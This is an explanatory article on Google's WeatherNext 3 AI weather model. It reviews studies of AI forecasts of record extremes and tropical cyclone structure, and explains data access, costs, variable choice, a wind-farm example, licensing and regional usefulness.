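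Someone forecasting electricity demand across a country might need whole members of the 5 km temperature. A program could build them using the 10 km output. At each place and hour, it would sort the 64 station temperatures and give the warmest to the member that is warmest in the 10 km output, the second warmest to the second-warmest member, and so on. Weather services already reorder locally corrected forecasts in similar ways, but Rasp and colleagues report no test of this with WeatherNext 3.

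### Record heat, cold and wind

Even the median and the probabilities can fail if the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi.

The study used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. In 2020, ERA5 values went beyond these limits 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. Each cell is counted separately at each time, so a single heatwave can add many to the total.

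Over the whole year, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was better at almost every lead time, especially in the first five days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft limit near the most extreme values in the training data. The equations in HRES apply to unprecedented weather as well as ordinary weather, whereas a neural network has to extrapolate from past examples. The researchers expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they train on the same historical data.

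They didn't test WeatherNext 3, however, and the AI models they did test are all older ones that make a single forecast. Such models predict the average of the possible outcomes, which could produce much the same pattern even if the models can extrapolate.

Suppose the best available information gives tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best forecast of the average is 38 °C. The temperature beats the record on 16% of such days and averages about 41 °C on those days, so the forecast is about 3 °C too low. On the 2% of days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, the average is 42.7 °C and the forecast is nearly 5 °C too low. The error grows with the margin over the record, even though no better forecast of the average is possible.

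In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue against reading the *Science Advances* result as a failure to extrapolate. They reason that HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so it reaches extreme values more often. This helps on days that turn out to set records but can increase the error on other days.

Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for the effect of selecting record-breaking events after they happened. They compared correct predictions with false alarms, and looked separately at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES did better in both checks. But Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the data used as truth could reverse the ranking. They also cite work in which single AI forecasts often held more information about extremes than HRES after both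 had the same statistical recalibration.

### What newer ensembles do with records

Comparing ensembles with ensembles is a more direct test. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with both raw and statistically post-processed ENS forecasts.

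| Measure for record heat | ENS | Post-processed ENS | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ENS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one predicted, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Post-processed ENS looks as good as WeatherNext 2 in the second row, but the third row shows that it caught so many records partly by predicting too many. WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number.

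During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than any ENS member had predicted in the forecasts from 36 and 12 hours before, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one observed.

Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979 to 2017, but this version of WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to the end of 2021, so some of the "records" may have been no hotter than weather in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on 2022 by using 1979 to 2021 as the baseline. Their test covered cold and wind as well as heat, and compared forecasts from WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles with those from ENS, two to ten days ahead.

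They measured how far a record fell relative to how much local extremes usually vary:

$$d=\frac{x-r}{s}.$$

Here $x$ is the new temperature, $r$ is the old record for that month, and $s$ is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest temperature. If the old record is 38 °C and $s$ is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 41 °C has a depth of 2. They then scored the forecasts with a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the temperature scale beyond the record. The score covers every day, including days without a record, so false alarms count against a model.

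The AI ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold at almost every lead time and depth. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because ENS predicted very deep records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank with depth and lead time. The test used a 1.5° grid, about 167 km at the equator, which smooths out most local extremes.

Wessel and colleagues also found that the choice of reference data matters more when evaluating forecasts of extremes than when evaluating average performance. In 2022, they counted 795,818 cases of record heat in the HRES starting fields and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI models' advantage became much smaller, and ENS had the better Brier score for records at 00 UTC.

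When tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record temperatures that was 10% better than that of ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of its ensemble, compared with 62–63% for ENS. A forecast for a 25 km grid cell can easily miss a record at a single station inside it.

### What could carry over to WeatherNext 3

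The averaging problem shouldn't affect WeatherNext 3's individual members, because CRPS rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. The problem returns if a user looks only at the ensemble average. In the example above, that average would still be 38 °C, and the user would miss the warning that 16% of members are above 40 °C.

The shortage of examples could still matter. WeatherNext 3 trained on more years than GraphCast, but no training set goes beyond the most extreme weather in the years it covers. Zhang and colleagues mention that FourCastNet, an earlier AI model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them.

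A local record may resemble weather elsewhere in the network's training data. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London but not in southern Spain, and the network uses the same weights everywhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on similar rain in other regions may explain why GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 so well. This would help little with a new record in one of the world's hottest deserts, because nowhere else would have provided an example.

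The results for WeatherNext 2 are encouraging because WeatherNext 3 uses the same basic method. But WeatherNext 3's ensembles are narrower for cyclone strength, so it may not be as well calibrated as WeatherNext 2 for other extremes. The 5 km temperature forecasts need a separate test, because Google's 5 °C filter may have removed real extremes from the training data. Google could use its existing 2024 forecasts to count how often record highs at held-out stations exceeded all 64 ensemble members.

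Extreme rain is the largest gap. Rasp and colleagues leave it to future work, Zhang and colleagues excluded rain because of ERA5's biases, and the two studies of newer ensembles didn't test it.

### Whether the storms obey physics

A forecast can put a storm in the right place and still give it an impossible structure. In a mature tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this gradient wind balance:

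$$\frac{v^2}{r}+fv=\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{dp}{dr}.$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $f$ depends on latitude, $\rho$ is the air density, and $dp/dr$ is how fast the pressure rises outwards. At 20° latitude, a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre requires the pressure to rise by about 6 hPa over 10 km. If a model's pressure map shows only half that rise, the matching wind is 35 m/s, so a wind map showing 50 m/s there would look convincing but be inconsistent with the pressure map.

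Weng and Gori checked this balance in storms from Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones* (2025). They simulated roughly 200 North Atlantic and western North Pacific storms from 2020 to 2025, all outside the models' training periods, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*.

Aurora and Pangu-Weather both reproduced the storms' tracks, forward speeds and outer sizes well. But they placed the ring of strongest wind too far from the centre, especially in extreme storms. Their winds also satisfied gradient wind balance less often than ERA5's did, with the largest departures near the centre. Aurora's storm strengths were closer to ERA5's than Pangu-Weather's were, although ERA5 makes the strongest storms too weak.

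Weng and Gori didn't test WeatherNext 3 either, and both models they tested make single forecasts. Averaging could explain part of the oversized core. If a storm's centre might be 50 km further east or west, the average of the possible wind maps has a broader, weaker ring of wind than any real storm would. WeatherNext 3's ensemble members avoid this averaging, but the model's training doesn't enforce the balance between wind and pressure.

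In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared the method WeatherNext 3 shares with WeatherNext 2 against ENS on storms from 2025. The method gave a higher probability than ENS to the storm's actual position for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But the strongest winds on its maps were generally weaker than those in the HRES starting fields, while the strongest winds in ENS were within 10% of the HRES values on average.

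The method did reproduce the link between strong wind and low pressure once Chalumeau and colleagues removed the effect of its weak winds, even though training never scored that link directly. This result is encouraging, but the check is looser than gradient wind balance because it uses only one wind speed and one pressure per storm in each member.

Rasp and colleagues publish no test of physical balances for WeatherNext 3. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, call for such tests alongside measures of average error. These tests matter most to people who feed whole wind fields into models of storm surge or damage. WeatherNext 3's storm table gives a separate estimate of the highest wind, but a surge model also needs the wind and pressure around the storm. Scaling up the wind map to match the table without adjusting the pressure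 could make the wind and pressure less consistent with each other.

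## Obtaining the forecasts and choosing the right product

Most people will see WeatherNext 3's forecasts in Google Search, the Gemini app or Maps, which need no special access. App makers can pay for the Maps Platform Weather API, which lets a program look up the weather at a given place. Anyone who wants the model's own output has to ask Google for access.

### Where the forecasts appear

| Product | What users get | Access | Cost |
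|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Gemini app, Maps | Ordinary forecasts | Open to the public | Free |
| Maps Platform Weather API | Current, hourly and daily weather for apps | Maps Platform account | 10,000 free requests a month, then a fee |
| BigQuery | Surface summary statistics, as database tables | On request | No data fee, but a charge for each query |
| Earth Engine | The same statistics, as map layers | On request | No data fee |
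| Cloud Storage, statistics | The same statistics, as files | On request | No data or transfer fee |
| Cloud Storage, full ensemble | All 64 members and the upper air | On request | No data fee, but users pay for transfers |

Google says the Weather API combines AI models, including WeatherNext, with traditional forecasting systems. A bad forecast in an app that uses the API may therefore be due to something other than WeatherNext 3, and anyone who wants to test the model needs its raw data.

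Google charges $0.15 per 1,000 Weather API requests after the free 10,000, and the rate falls in steps to $0.038 above five million. An app that makes a million requests a month would pay about $107.

To get the raw data, users submit a form with the email address of their Google account. They don't need a paid cloud contract. Google usually approves requests within five to seven business days, and one approval covers all three data services. People who only want to look at maps can use Weather Lab, Google's website for its experimental forecasts.

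The summary statistics are the ensemble mean and the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. They cover every hourly surface variable but not the upper air. BigQuery suits a company that wants to combine forecasts with its own records, such as a list of shops. BigQuery charges by the amount of data a query reads, and Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on BigQuery* warns that asking for a single row doesn't reduce the bill. To keep the cost down, a query has to specify the run and the place. Earth Engine is more convenient for combining forecasts with satellite images or land-use maps.

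The full ensemble is much larger. One variable at 10 km resolution from a 15-day run has about 150 billion values. At four bytes each, they take up 600 gigabytes before compression. Google keeps the files in its us-east1 region in the United States and charges users for moving data elsewhere. Users can avoid this charge by running their programs in the same region.

### When each run arrives

Rasp and colleagues assumed that forecasts become available seven hours after their nominal start. Google's delivery schedule is slightly slower.

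| Run | Cloud Storage | BigQuery and Earth Engine |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3, six-hourly | 7 h 45 min | 8 h 10 min |
| WeatherNext 3, other hours | 7 h 10 min | 7 h 25 min |
| WeatherNext 2 | 6 h 50 min | 7 h 30 min |

WeatherNext 3's 15-day forecasts arrive about 40 to 55 minutes later than WeatherNext 2's. That delay is small compared with the roughly six hours of lead time that Rasp and colleagues say the new model gains in the upper air.

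These times typically vary by 15 minutes, and a delay in the satellite data or ECMWF's analysis can add an hour or more. A program should therefore check which run has arrived rather than rely on a fixed schedule.

### Choosing a rain and temperature variable

WeatherNext 3 offers three forecasts of hourly rain and two of temperature at 2 m. The table uses the names from Google's data.

| Variable | Learned from | Best suited to |
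|---|---|---|
| `experimental_tp_1hr` | PARDIG | Most rain forecasts |
| `imerg_tp_1hr` | IMERG | Flood or crop models calibrated on IMERG |
| `total_precipitation_1hr` | ECMWF's data | Systems already adjusted to ECMWF's rain |
| `station_head_temperature_2m` (5 km) | Weather stations | A particular town, farm or road |
| `temperature_2m` (10 km) | ECMWF's data | Antarctica, and uses that need whole ensemble members |

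The names of the rain variables are misleading. The forecast labelled "experimental" did best against US radar, and the plainly named `total_precipitation_1hr` did worst. Google's sample BigQuery queries use `total_precipitation_1hr`, so a developer who copies them will get the weaker forecast. Comparing all three forecasts is worthwhile in high mountains in winter and near the poles, where PARDIG is least reliable.

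Adding up percentiles of hourly rain doesn't generally give the same percentile of the total. If a shower is certain to pass within the next 12 hours and is equally likely in each hour, the chance of rain in any one hour is only 8%, so even the 90th percentile is zero for every hour. The 12 percentiles then add up to zero, even though rain is certain. Adding up the hourly means gives the correct average total, but it doesn't show how much the total could vary.

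The summary statistics don't include a chance of rain either. If the 75th percentile is zero and the 90th is above zero, the chance is between 10 and 25%. A user has to count members in the full ensemble to get a more exact figure, or to get the chance of more than 20 mm in a day.

For temperature, the 5 km forecast is usually the better choice because it had much smaller errors at weather stations. The 10 km forecast is safer for calculations that follow one member from hour to hour, since the 5 km members can jump between six-hour steps. Relative humidity is best calculated from temperature and dew point on the same grid, because mixing grids can put the dew point above the temperature and give a humidity above 100%.

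### Two questions from a wind-farm operator

For an operator who needs the wind at 100 m for the next 36 hours, the best source is the newest hourly run in BigQuery's 10 km table. At 16:30 UTC on a Monday, that run has a nominal start of 09 UTC and ends at 09 UTC on Wednesday, and the operator needs it only until 04:30 UTC that day. If deliveries are on time, the newest run always covers at least the next 38 hours and 50 minutes. Coverage is shortest just before a new six-hourly run arrives.

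The operator should use the wind speed that Google provides instead of calculating it from the average eastward and northward winds. If half the members have a west wind of 10 m/s and the other half an east wind of 10 m/s, the average eastward wind is zero, even though every member has enough wind to turn the blades.

The mean wind speed isn't enough to calculate the mean power. If half the members predict 6 m/s and half 10 m/s, the mean is 8 m/s. But power rises with the cube of wind speed until the turbine reaches its maximum output, so the mean power is proportional to

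$$\frac{6^3+10^3}{2}=608,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 8^3=512.$$

Using the mean wind speed would understate the expected power by 16%. Percentiles don't have this problem as long as power never falls as wind speed rises. The 10th percentile of wind speed then gives the 10th percentile of power. This condition fails in storms, when turbines shut down to prevent damage.

The operator also wants to know how likely two sites are to stop together because of light wind. Turbines typically need about 3 m/s to start. Suppose 16 of the 64 members forecast less than that at each site at a given hour, so each site has a 25% chance of stopping. The summary statistics don't show whether the same 16 members are below the threshold at both sites, so the chance that both stop could be anything from 0 to 25%. It would be about 6% if the stoppages were independent.

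For this, the operator needs the full ensemble on Cloud Storage, again on the 10 km grid. A program counts the members in which both sites are below 3 m/s at the same hour. If 12 members meet this condition, the chance is 12/64, or 19%. With 64 members, random error alone makes this estimate uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

The newest hourly run can answer this question for the next 36 hours, but next week requires the latest six-hourly run. In both cases the program has to read all six hourly values in each step, because the full ensemble store groups hourly values into six-hour steps. Some of Google's sample code selects only the last hour of each step, which could miss a calm spell lasting two or three hours. Two sites in the same 10 km cell would also have identical forecasts, so they would always appear to stop together.

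### Past forecasts for testing

Before relying on these figures, the operator should compare past forecasts with wind measurements from both sites. Google provides all 24 daily runs from January 2026 onwards. For 2024 and 2025, it provides eight runs a day: the four six-hourly runs and four 48-hour runs that start at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC.

The most reliable test period starts in July 2026, after the production model's training data end. Google's archive guides don't specify which trained version made the earlier forecasts. If it was the production model, a local correction based on those forecasts would probably underestimate the uncertainty in live forecasts.

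In its catalogue entry for the 5 km data, Google also warns that the operational model's accuracy may differ from the published results, which is another reason to check the forecasts locally.

### What the licence allows

The licence depends on the time a forecast describes rather than when Google issued it. Google's experimental terms cover data for the past hour and the future. Data for earlier times are under CC BY 4.0, which lets people share and adapt them, even commercially, if they credit the source. A forecast made on Monday for noon on Thursday therefore stays under the experimental terms until 13:00 on Thursday.

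Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for live forecasts. This version dates from June 2025, when the experimental terms covered data up to 48 hours old. Google has since shortened that period to one hour and may have changed other clauses.

Under the 2025 version, the wind-farm operator can use live forecasts for any internal purpose. A company can also publish a product made from them, such as a power forecast, if nobody could easily recover the original data from it. The company can't publish the forecasts themselves. Cropping a map, changing its colours or adding a fixed percentage doesn't count as making a new product.

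Google doesn't charge for live data under these terms, but it can introduce fees with a month's written notice. It can also change or withdraw the data, and it limits its total liability to $500. A business that depends on the forecasts would be wise to have another source ready. The terms exclude residents of several countries, including Japan, South Korea and Indonesia.

ECMWF's licence is much simpler. It releases its AI forecasts for free as soon as they are ready, under CC BY 4.0, so anyone can republish them or sell products based on them. For a website that wants to offer downloads of live forecast data, this could matter more than WeatherNext 3's higher accuracy.

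### What Google has and hasn't opened

Google has not released WeatherNext 3's weights, the numbers the network learned in training. In November 2026, Google's list of downloadable models included WeatherNext 2, its cyclone version, and the older GenCast and GraphCast, but not WeatherNext 3.

Custom runs also still use WeatherNext 2. Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a paid cloud service that lets customers choose the number of members and the length of the forecast, and supply their own starting conditions. Customers need separate approval from Google and have to request powerful graphics processors, because the default allowance is zero. The terms forbid using the model or its forecasts to develop a competing product.

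Because WeatherNext 3 is closed, outside researchers can't remove the satellite images from its input to measure how much they help, or start it from another centre's analysis. They can only study the forecasts that Google publishes.

WeatherNext 2-mini, which Google released openly in August 2026, is the easiest version to run independently. According to Hugging Face, it fits on a small graphics processor and can even run on an ordinary processor. It is useful for teaching and trying out ideas, but its 1° grid is far too coarse for local forecasts.

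Google's *Release notes* date the launch of WeatherNext 3 to 31 August 2026, three days before the announcement. Google's data guides now list the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, which weren't in the catalogue at launch.

Google has also opened two of the datasets behind the model, PARDIG and the satellite mosaic, which it calls SatWeave. Other groups can therefore train their own models on the same satellite images, even though they can't run Google's. According to Google DeepMind, SatWeave has 17 wavelength bands, six more than WeatherNext 3 uses.

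### Public data and official warnings

WeatherNext 3 depends on public organisations at nearly every stage. They provide ECMWF's analyses, the weather satellites, NASA's IMERG and many of the station readings. Google's model makes it cheaper to turn these data into a forecast, but the satellites, stations and analyses still need funding.

Changes at these organisations can reduce the forecasts' accuracy. Google's *Model deprecation* warns that WeatherNext 2 may have become less accurate after ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026, and recommends moving to WeatherNext 3, which Google trained on data from the upgraded system. WeatherNext 3 could have the same problem after a future upgrade unless Google retrains it in time.

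Known outside users mostly work with earlier versions. Open-Meteo, a weather data service, offers all 64 members of WeatherNext 2 through its own API. Google developed that model's cyclone forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and CIRA, a research institute in Colorado. This shows that weather services take Google's methods seriously, but not that any of them relies on WeatherNext 3 for everyday forecasts.

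Google tells users never to rely on WeatherNext 3 alone to protect life and property, and to follow warnings from their national weather service. It also requires people who publish findings from the data to state that these are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". Yet Google's announcement names emergency responders and air traffic controllers among the people it wants to help. They could reasonably use the forecasts as one source among several, but Google leaves them responsible for that decision.

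To turn a forecast into a warning, someone also has to decide whether 80 mm of rain is dangerous in a particular valley, given the state of the river and the people living beside it, and then tell those people what to do. National services have the local knowledge and legal authority to do this.

### Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region

On cost, Google has a good argument that its 5 km forecasts will especially help Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Google already runs WeatherNext 3 for the whole globe, so serving another country adds very little computation, and that country doesn't need its own supercomputer. Anyone with a phone can see forecasts based on the model, and a weather service can get the summary statistics without paying a data fee.

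The dense station networks that Google trained on are mainly in Europe and North America, so the forecasts may be less accurate elsewhere. Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks* reports that many parts of Africa have little or no ground data, which makes predictions less accurate. This shortage also makes it hard to measure the errors.

Where weather stations are sparse, the case for WeatherNext 3 is stronger for rain than for temperature. PARDIG and IMERG cover the tropics from space, so the model could learn about rain over the Congo even though there are few gauges there. The hourly satellite images cover Africa as well as Europe. The 5 km temperature forecast depends more on thermometers, and over a remote plateau it may be little better than ECMWF's analysis adjusted for height.

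If the exclusions in the 2025 licence terms still apply, residents of Indonesia, one of the largest countries in the region Google says it wants to help, can't use the live data directly. They would have to rely on Google's consumer products or ECMWF's open forecasts.

National weather services could test Google's claim themselves. Many have readings they don't share internationally, so WeatherNext 3 can't have trained on them. A service with unshared readings from even 30 stations could compare them with Google's and ECMWF's forecasts for the same days, from July 2026 onwards. It would then know which forecast to use in its own country and where a correction or a new station would help most.
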